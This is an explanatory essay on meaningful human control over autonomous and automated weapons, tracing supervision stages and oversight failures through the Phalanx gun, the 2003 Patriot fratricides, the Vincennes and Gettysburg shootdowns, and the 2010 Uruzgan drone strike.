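# Meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons: what a commander or test overseer can and cannot achieve

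## Who supervises an autonomous weapon, and when

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against missiles, radars and warships. Governments have spent more than ten years discussing how to restrict them, and most proposals rely on a human supervisor, either a commander who authorises or watches the weapon or an official who oversees its tests. How much the supervisor can achieve depends a great deal on when they act, because what they know and what they can still change differ between stages of the weapon's life.

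### A gun that fires by itself

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these weapons select targets. After someone activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and it fires when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target. So the person who activates it does not choose the particular object it hits, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will strike. A landmine counts as an autonomous weapon, because none of this requires artificial intelligence. A drone that steers itself but leaves the choice of target to a pilot does not count, nor does software that only recommends targets to an officer.

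Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meaningful Human Command* that no definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted. The most cited one, from a US Defense Department directive, is close to the ICRC's. British doctrine used to be much more restrictive, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems that understand a commander's intent. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) object that no existing or foreseeable weapon does that, so the definition would leave nothing to regulate. Disagreement over the definition may be narrowing. In a working paper for the August talks in Geneva, the ICRC (2026) called the negotiators' draft characterisation "workable and principled".

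The US Navy has mounted the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, on ships since 1980 as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. According to the Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun can search for, evaluate and track threats, fire at them, and check whether it has destroyed them, all on its own. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and holds 1,550, so a full magazine lasts about twenty seconds.

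A crew can supervise such a gun in three ways. With a human in the loop, the gun finds a missile and holds fire until a sailor approves. With a human on the loop, the gun shoots unless the sailor stops it. With the human off the loop, nobody can intervene once the gun is on. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the approving human a "gate" and the watching human a "switch". The two jobs can look nearly identical, since in both a person watches a track on a screen with a finger near a button. But if that person is distracted, confused or too slow, the gun that needs approval holds fire, while the other one shoots.

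These labels can also become meaningless when operators have too little time. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, finds that operators of air defence systems, whether in or on the loop, often have only a couple of seconds to decide. If operators have less time to veto an attack than they need to understand the screen, they are in practice off the loop.

### Who can change what

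Firing is one moment in a long sequence. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in an online law journal, spreads human control across developers, commanders and operators. With testing and later review added, the sequence for a weapon like Phalanx looks roughly like this:

| Stage | Who acts | What they can change | What is out of their reach |
|---|---|---|---|
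| Design | Engineers and software developers | Sensors, target profile, the operator's display, whether a stop control exists | The place, time and target of any real attack |
| Testing and legal review | Test overseer, military lawyers | Whether trials go on, and whether the weapon enters service | Behaviour that no trial provoked |
| Authorisation | Commander | Whether to use the weapon, where, for how long, against what | The particular object that will trigger a strike |
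| Activation | Commander or operator | The moment of switching on, and the mode | Anything that enters the area afterwards |
| Supervision | Operator, sometimes with the commander | A single attack, if there is time | The design, and usually the orders |
| Review after the attack | Investigators, commanders, developers | Settings, training and rules for next time | The attack itself |

The test overseer supervises trials of the weapon, can stop them, and reports whether the weapon is fit for use. The Navy ran operational tests of the Phalanx gun aboard the USS Bigelow in 1977, a year before production began, according to the Defense Department's GulfLINK page *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. Testing continued long afterwards. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship systems command, describes a centre at Dahlgren that built its own simulation software to plan, conduct and evaluate the gun's live-fire tests.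 The overseer's verdict applies to every gun of the type, so it covers more than any decision by an officer at sea. But the overseer never sees the situations in which the gun is later used, such as an incoming missile with a fishing boat behind it.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that a system can behave predictably at sea and unpredictably in a city, and that even a predictable action can have a surprising result. A verdict on a weapon can also go out of date. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC holds that they must repeat this review if a software change, including one the machine has learned, alters how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

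A commander is the officer with authority to order, approve or forbid an attack; a mission commander directs one mission and its crew. The mission commander's role is at authorisation and activation, and sometimes extends to supervising the operator during the attack. UNIDIR (2022) distinguishes control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and control through human-machine interaction while the weapon is running. Other people have fixed most of the parameters by the time a mission commander takes over, so control over the environment is usually the strongest form of control left. For example, switching on an automatic gun in open ocean is a very different decision from switching it on in a crowded strait.

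Just Security goes further and argues that operators have in some ways the least control of anyone in the chain, even though the public tends to see them as the ultimate safeguard. This seems right for a ship's gun, because an operator who is given a poor target profile, a wide firing zone and two seconds to act has very little left to decide. But Baum and Laux note that limits set in advance shape only what a system may do, and that later review affects only later decisions. Once the gun has locked on to the wrong aircraft, only the operator can still save the aircraft.

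### What the commander must judge at activation

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC puts the start at activation, because no human judgement is guaranteed after that point. On this view the commander must be satisfied, before switching on, that every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period of use, would comply with three rules of war:

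- Distinction: attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, and must spare civilians (unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting), civilian objects, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
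- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets, to minimise harm to civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

It is fairly easy to judge that an incoming missile is a lawful target, because it is a military object by nature and will remain one. Trucks are harder to judge. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to hit utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which could equally react to similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. People are harder still, since a sensor may not distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it. For this reason the ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and restricts the rest to objects that are military by nature. It also wants effective supervision while the weapon is active, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues after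 the weapon is activated.

### How "meaningful human control" caught on

The phrase "meaningful human control", which dominates this debate, comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on weapon reviews. The group was responding to British ministers, who had promised that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". A Ministry of Defence doctrine note, however, described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step that could be entirely legal. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control rules out almost nothing unless it specifies what that control involves.

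It therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. And the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The phrase spread faster than these requirements did. By 2014, UNIDIR observed, many states had welcomed the idea as a useful basis for discussion, but people often dropped the words "over individual attacks", so it was unclear whether the control applied to the weapon, its targeting functions or each strike. Diplomats can understand the phrase without technical training, and Amoroso and Tamburrini credit its "constructive ambiguity" with bridging positions that a precise definition would have divided. The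 ambiguity was partly deliberate. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, write that the particulars stayed open to foster conversation and agreement, and Article 36 (2016) described the phrase as a way of structuring debate.

The vague wording leaves open whether turning on Phalanx, the ship's gun, is the "positive action" that starts an attack on a missile nobody has yet seen. In its paper, Article 36 reported the argument that such guns are lawful because the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it runs, but complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those limits must be. UNIDIR cited the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many uncontroversial weapons already in service would fail one early proposal for a minimum standard. Meanwhile, Bode argues, armed forces have been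 settling the meaning through practice, as decades of using highly automated air defences have made a reduced human role look normal. Philosophers have since proposed stricter tests, including tracking (the system responds to the relevant human reasons) and tracing (its actions lead back to a person who understood them and their own responsibility). Negotiators have moved on to other wordings, such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

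### Three things control is supposed to achieve

Part of the difficulty is that people want human control for different reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini separate three.

One aim of human control is to reduce wrongful deaths, since a person may catch errors that a machine makes and a human would not. Image-recognition systems, for example, have mistaken school buses for ostriches. Another aim is to ensure that somebody can answer for the deaths that do occur. The ICRC asks who will explain why an autonomous weapon struck a civilian bus. The last aim is to respect the people under attack, which on this view requires that a moral agent actually decide whether they live or die. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the UN and the Red Cross appealed to something like this in August 2026 when they called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral red line".

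An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the navy requires a sailor to approve every shot at an incoming missile. An inquiry can then identify who approved a shot. But if the missile arrives before the sailor decides, the crew may die, and if the sailor learns to press the button every time, the approval catches no errors. Or suppose an officer accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the gun does. A victim's family then has someone to hold to account, but this doesn't change what the gun hits.

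Newer versions of Phalanx can engage helicopters and small fast boats as well as missiles. Automatic fire against a missile probably saves lives, and it violates no one's dignity because nobody is aboard. Against a crewed boat, the same gun with the same settings and supervisor selects people to kill. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that machines free of fear and anger might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. If so, removing the human could reduce wrongful deaths and still leave nobody who decided on any particular one. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that a machine with a better average record could still make a disastrous mistake that a person could have caught. Their answer is fair, but it assumes that someone is in a position to catch the mistake.

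### When an overseer is effective

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) write with civilian AI in mind, such as hiring software and factory robots, and take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The first is causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the workplace ignores by default. A real option still counts even if using it has significant drawbacks. The second is epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect, but a symbol marked "hostile" on a screen is hardly enough for the gun's operator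 without some idea of how often that symbol is wrong.

Self-control, the third condition, means that the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A split-second reflex can meet this condition, since someone who slams the stop button to save a colleague is still in charge of what they do. The fourth condition, fitting intentions, means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other legitimate interests.

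Several ordinary pressures weaken these conditions. An overseer with only a few seconds' warning may lack knowledge and, in extreme cases, the power to override, because the chance passes before they can act. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It is especially likely when the machine performs well, since it then seems reasonable to attend to something else, and a reliable weapon can therefore end up poorly supervised. Accountability can also weaken oversight, because an overseer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding.

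Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as meeting the first three conditions, so effectiveness requires moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By this definition, a sailor whose stop button doesn't work is neither effective nor morally responsible, even if formally assigned to supervise the weapon. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) found a consistent pattern in how people feel. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had one. Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, but a navy that wants its operators to feel responsible for a decision should probably give them a meaningful choice.

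Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues' scheme leaves open how much is enough in a given setting. Its objectives do not include respect for the target. Fitting intentions are also harder to specify in war than in an office. Their example of a role conflict is a personnel manager who must keep hiring fair and also pick the best candidates. A test overseer who answers for a programme's schedule has a similar conflict. A mission commander has a worse one, because holding fire may lower the risk to strangers by raising the risk to the commander's own crew, and an instruction to reduce risk does not specify whose risk comes first.

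## Patriot missile crews in 2003: supervising a weapon with seconds to decide

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot fires guided missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles, and crews were supervising it both times. British and American investigators reconstructed what the crews knew, so we can ask why the crews didn't catch the machine's mistakes.

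### From radar echo to launch

When a Patriot radar detects an object, the computer opens a "track", a running record of the object's position and movement, and then classifies the object. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio signal, part of a system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. But an object that doesn't respond may also be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

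The crew sees a symbol showing how the computer has classified a track. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe the two main jobs. A tactical control officer identifies the track and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile. How much the officer decides depends on the mode. Hawley (2017), who worked with the system for more than 35 years as an Army engineering psychologist, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

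Engineers took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the risk of a mistaken shot mattered little by comparison. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and returning bombers. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence what the computer does next.

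### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator instantly.

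The checks available to the crew agreed with the computer, and the RAF's board of inquiry examined why. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought they should have matched the known Iraqi threat. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave the aircrew no warning. Nobody had loaded the battery with the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

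The crew could have held fire. The board judged that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. Waiting also meant risking their own lives if the symbol was right. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. In Sterz and colleagues' terms for effective oversight, the crew had causal power but very little epistemic access.

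### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to their carrier, when a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and judged that it was one of the targets. US Central Command found that the matching reports left operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The tactical director at the command centre gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to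 prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

The accounts don't fully agree. The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC story, the same military summary described an order to bring the battery to "launch status", in breach of procedure. That fits Hawley's version better. Central Command also described operators mistaking a jet for a missile. Hawley thinks radar interference had produced a false track, and that the interceptor, with no missile there to hit, locked on to the F/A-18 with its own seeker. If so, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two radars of the same design can produce the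 same false track.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, but a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father said the missiles destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds. In that time, the director, who thought he had only ordered a preparation, would have had to notice the launch, realise the target was friendly and call for an abort. Hawley attributes the board's view to hindsight, which seems fair.

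### Why crews follow the machine

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of excessive trust in machines. Automation bias is ignoring evidence that contradicts the machine, or failing to look for it. Complacency is watching a machine less carefully because you assume it is working. Both can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded.

*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) reviews experiments on automation bias. People with a machine's help do better than people without it when the machine works, but worse when it errs, even if they are free to ignore it. Pilots trusted engine-fire detectors too much even when they knew the detectors could fail. This overreliance tends to be stronger when people have less to do in the process and when other tasks compete for their attention.

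The Tornado shootdown fits the definition of automation bias rather poorly, although it is a standard example. The crew checked the one independent source they had, the transponder, and the result was consistent with the computer's classification. Most of the excessive trust seems to have come from the training and firing doctrine, which taught crews to treat that classification as settled.

A crew that knew only how well Patriot hit missiles could not have known how likely an alarm was to be wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against real missiles. Crews engaged all nine that threatened defended areas, and probably destroyed every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, so even rare errors could make up a large share of the alarms. If, for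 illustration, the system mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would produce about two false alarms alongside nine real ones, and 18% of the alarms would be friendly aircraft. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among eleven engagements, the same proportion.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, why automating more of a job can leave the operator worse prepared. Engineers automate the parts they understand well enough to program and leave the operator the rest, which tends to include the rare and confusing cases. These take more skill than routine work, but operators get less practice because the machine now does the routine work. People are also bad at watching for a failure that almost never happens. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the Patriot operator's problem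 as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

According to Hawley, the Army made this harder after 1991 by using less experienced crews and cutting their training, much of which consisted of rote drills. Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The job can still fall to junior officers. In TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched*, General Dan Caine describes Patriot's defence of Al Udeid air base in 2025 and asks reporters to imagine a tactical director who is a first lieutenant aged 25 or 26.

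### The USS Vincennes

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the American cruiser USS Vincennes on 3 July 1988 is evidence against having crews trust the machine less and their own judgement more. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar and weapons control, tracked the airliner largely correctly as it climbed and sent a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain had a little under four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

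Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the crew's reports with the ship's data tapes. The investigators attributed the errors to stress and expectation. The crew expected an attack, and once someone called the aircraft an F-14, others interpreted later readings to fit. The display didn't help, because operators had to compare successive altitude figures to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

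So more human judgement is not always safer, and here a more faithful reading of the machine's data would probably have saved the airliner. The case is a weaker argument for removing people altogether, because Aegis had not labelled the aircraft an airliner, and it is hard to know what an automatic mode would have done with an unidentified aircraft approaching a ship in battle. People also sometimes overrule a machine correctly, as Coco recalls Stanislav Petrov doing in 1983, when the Soviet officer dismissed a computer warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Petrov had a reason for doubt that came from outside the machine, since a nuclear war was unlikely to start with only a handful of missiles.

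### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, first responded by withdrawing their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews then needed specific permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

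Other remedies were less costly. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, safe return corridors for aircraft, and a fix for the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had already fixed it. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command posts and software that classifies objects better. Trainers began teaching crews how to question a classification. But Hawley found that training was not much longer than before, and that crews in operational tests still made errors like those of 2003 when events did not go as planned.

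This also matters for the test overseer, because the people who controlled training and doctrine did not act on evidence that had existed for years. Hawley writes that operational tests had produced some of the same kinds of incidents before 2003, and in 1992 he had drafted a paper warning about the automatic mode.

### The Gettysburg and later cases

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18s that its crew had mistaken for anti-ship missiles. The ship was protecting a carrier group in the Red Sea against the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile struck, and the second missile passed a plane length or two behind the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly and that the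 sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

Investigators criticized this captain much more harshly than earlier investigators had criticized the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information available, and faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) adds a "lack of forceful backup", which roughly means that nobody challenged the captain hard enough.

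The supervisors also had more time than the Patriot crews, at least after the first shot. Someone said over the radio "Stop shooting at us", but according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The second missile followed the first by about a minute, so even a quick order might have come too late to prevent it. But the Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet and did not fire on it.

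Friendly fire doesn't require a highly automated weapon. Al-Monitor's *Three US F-15s shot down in Kuwait 'friendly fire' incident* (2026) reported the loss of three American jets in March 2026, during Iranian attacks. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, attributed all three losses to a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot, though many people had first suspected a ground battery. Investigators were asking the familiar questions of whether IFF had worked and whether the Kuwaitis knew the planned routes. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that another US aircraft shot down an American F-16 on 4 December 2026.

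### What a few seconds allow

A supervisor on the loop who has only seconds to decide can use what they already know but can't look for more information. During the 2003 war, Patriot operators saw missiles that did not exist and American aircraft labelled as missiles. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes a witness who was in a command post when a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Someone who knows that false tracks are common can object that quickly, but an operator who has learned to trust the system has no reason to.

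The supervisor can also wait. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the missile had been real, the Patriot crew might have died. Nobody can weigh those risks properly in a minute, so commanders have to do it beforehand, for example by telling crews how long they can safely hold fire, and when and by which route friendly aircraft will return. Judging by White's ten seconds, aborting after launch is a poor substitute for waiting.

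Most of the measures that would have helped in 2003 had to be taken by people with days or months to act, who could have narrowed the classification criteria, loaded the IFF codes, or kept a battery without its radios out of combat. Choosing between automatic and semi-automatic mode is harder. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack can overwhelm operators who insist on approving each shot, and would use automatic mode in that case. Semi-automatic mode suits airspace full of returning friendly aircraft. In 2003 commanders faced ballistic missiles and thousands of friendly flights in the same airspace, so either mode carried a serious risk.

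## The Uruzgan drone strike of 2010: a chain of supervisors and the pressure to strike

On 21 February 2010, American forces in the Afghan province of Uruzgan followed three vehicles carrying civilians for more than three and a half hours before helicopters destroyed the vehicles. No autonomous weapon took part, since a crew in Nevada flew the Predator drone that watched the vehicles, and helicopter crews fired the missiles. But the supervisors had much longer than the Patriot crews of 2003, who had about a minute to decide, and the unusually full record shows how they used the extra time. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the official transcript of the drone crew's conversations in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, compiled some 2,000 pages of interviews, maps and messages.

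### The vehicles near Khod

At three in the morning, a US Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod with 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a bomb factory. The villagers had gone. On intercepted radio traffic, insurgents were calling for fighters to gather and attack. A few miles north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles driving towards the village.

Only the vehicles' presence in the area linked them to the radio messages. The team's air controller nevertheless told the gunship crew that "those vehicles are bad" and that the team would have to work on getting enough to engage them, according to *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), an Article 36 study of the transcript. The gunship crew couldn't confirm any weapons and suggested using a Predator, which had a better camera, to check. The Predator began tracking the vehicles at about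 5:10. The gunship left at 5:34, short of fuel, and two Kiowa helicopters attacked at 8:46.

Elders from the victims' villages named 23 dead. Holder reports that American investigators identified only 15 or 16. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), however, gives "up to 23" killed and 12 injured, out of more than 30 people in the vehicles. The passengers were Hazaras, a minority whom the Taliban have persecuted, and they were travelling together and in the dark for safety. The Americans watching them found both precautions suspicious.

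### Who could see, and who could stop it

Much of what follows comes from Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory from McHale's file. At least six groups of people had some part in the decision:

| Who | Where | What they had to go on | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground force commander and air controller | With the team at Khod | Radio reports from the drone crew, intercepted messages, no view of the vehicles | Order the strike or wait |
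| Drone pilot, sensor operator, mission intelligence coordinator | Nevada | Live video, typed messages from the analysts | Choose what to tell the air controller |
| Video analysts ("screeners") | Florida | The same video, a digital map | Send typed messages to the coordinator and to Kandahar |
| Special operations centre | Kandahar | The same video, maps, the team's reports | Advise the ground force commander, or forbid the strike |
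| Its parent headquarters | Bagram | The same video | Press for a strike, or forbid it |
| Two Kiowa crews | Overhead at the end | Radio briefings, then their own eyes | Hold fire |

In the drone crew, the pilot spoke to the air controller by radio, the sensor operator ran the camera, and the coordinator handled the analysts' messages. Different people met different parts of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. The ground force commander could stop the attack but knew little about the target, and the analysts who had that knowledge could not speak to him.

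Only the helicopter crews stopped the attack, and they had already hit all three vehicles by then. They ceased fire when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

### What happened to the reports

At 5:36 the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and at 5:38 they reported two. The sensor operator swore and doubted that Afghans would have children out at that hour. The pilot asked why the analysts had not said "possible child", and why they were so quick to report children but not rifles. He then radioed the controller that there were two "possible children". Geographical Imaginations notes that the analysts' messages, as an intelligence sergeant read them out to McHale, contained no such qualification. The pilot explained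 that he said "possible" whenever the crew was unsure of an analyst's call.

Two hours later the pilot passed on a count of 21 "military-age males", no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed an age of about 12 without consulting the analysts, and the pilot said early teens. The analysts went along with "adolescents" and then cut the number to one. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder points out that nothing on the ground changed in those two minutes. The controller's remark had some basis in experience, since the team worked with Afghan fighters as young as 12, but nobody had seen this child with a weapon.

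Reports of weapons became more certain as people passed them on. At 5:34 the analysts saw one possible rifle. Two minutes later, according to the Kandahar log, the ground force commander reported that surveillance had positively identified 43 to 55 armed people in two groups. When the Kiowas took off at about 6:30, their commander believed that 35 to 50 Taliban and two or three trucks with heavy weapons were closing in on the team. The ground force commander had asked for helicopters as a precaution, but the helicopter base received the request as an emergency call from troops already in a fight.

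The drone crew eventually counted three rifles, and the analysts agreed, but the passengers had none. Although the analysts were right about the children, their agreement about the rifles made the pilot more confident in a mistake. The crew also did not count the lack of visible weapons in the passengers' favour. Early on, the pilot explained it by saying that Afghans hid rifles in their clothes, and when passengers later got out without any, the crew assumed they had left them in the vehicles.

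Some time before seven, the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. An analyst in Florida wrote that they seemed to be leaving the area, and then that the vehicles were too far from the troops to be flanking them (circling to attack from the side). The coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell, and the pilot never passed the analysts' view to the controller. The pilot told investigators that assuming a flanking move was "the most conservative call" because it kept the troops safe. One investigator, a former brigade commander, had thought "conservative" meant not firing. When asked whether the convoy could have done anything to avoid the attack, the controller said it could have travelled north.

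### The lawyer and the colonel

The officer running the night shift at Kandahar had been in the job for three weeks, and he let his seniors sleep. The captain who relieved him at 7:35 noticed that the vehicles were moving away, and sent for a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan asked for the distance to the team, which came to 12.8 km, and advised that there were insufficient grounds for a strike. He saw no hostile act or intent, thought the reported child must be quite young to be recognisable on such poor video, and recommended a show of force instead. (He was less clear under questioning, when he also said that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat throughout.)

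Meanwhile Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the headquarters at Bagram, walked into its operations centre and asked, "Have we dropped?" His deputy told him that the ground force commander was right to wait until he could see the vehicles. Benton angrily disagreed, and at 8:20 he had the Kandahar commander, Lieutenant Colonel Petit, brought to the phone. Benton gave no direct order, but Petit understood his guidance as "to put lethal fires on them". Benton said afterwards that he had wanted to limit collateral damage.

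Benton thought the vehicles were getting closer to Khod. He had not looked at a map, and when an investigator pointed out the direction indicator in the corner of the video, he admitted he had missed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes how live video can prompt commanders to decide before they understand what they are seeing.

After the call, Petit's staff settled on a milder plan in which Apache helicopters would stop the vehicles and troops would search them. The ground force commander did not know about this plan or the lawyer's advice. New intercepts had convinced him that insurgents were about to surround his team, so he cleared the Kiowas to attack. He said he had told Kandahar beforehand, but the reports available to McHale's team stop at 6:50. The captain on duty insisted that Kandahar would have stopped the strike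 if it had known.

Benton's call is the clearest example in the file of a senior officer pressing for a killing, but it probably didn't cause this strike, because nothing suggests that it reached the man who decided. The lawyer's objection didn't reach him either. To contact him, Kandahar apparently had to type a message to the drone crew. The crew would then radio the controller, who would ask him to switch on a satellite phone.

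### Four pressures towards the strike

The wish to protect the troops is well documented, and the danger in the area was real. Insurgents with heavy machine guns were exchanging fire with an Afghan checkpoint further south. But people disagreed about how near the threat from these vehicles was. The ground force commander thought the vehicles could reach him in fifteen to twenty minutes, while one of the helicopter pilots thought it would take about three hours. The American rules of engagement left room for this disagreement, since they allowed force in self-defence against an "imminent" threat and added that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The Joint Civilian Casualty Study's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), a declassified US military study, reports that NATO's rules were narrower and that allied troops in the same position first had to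 rule out harm to civilians.

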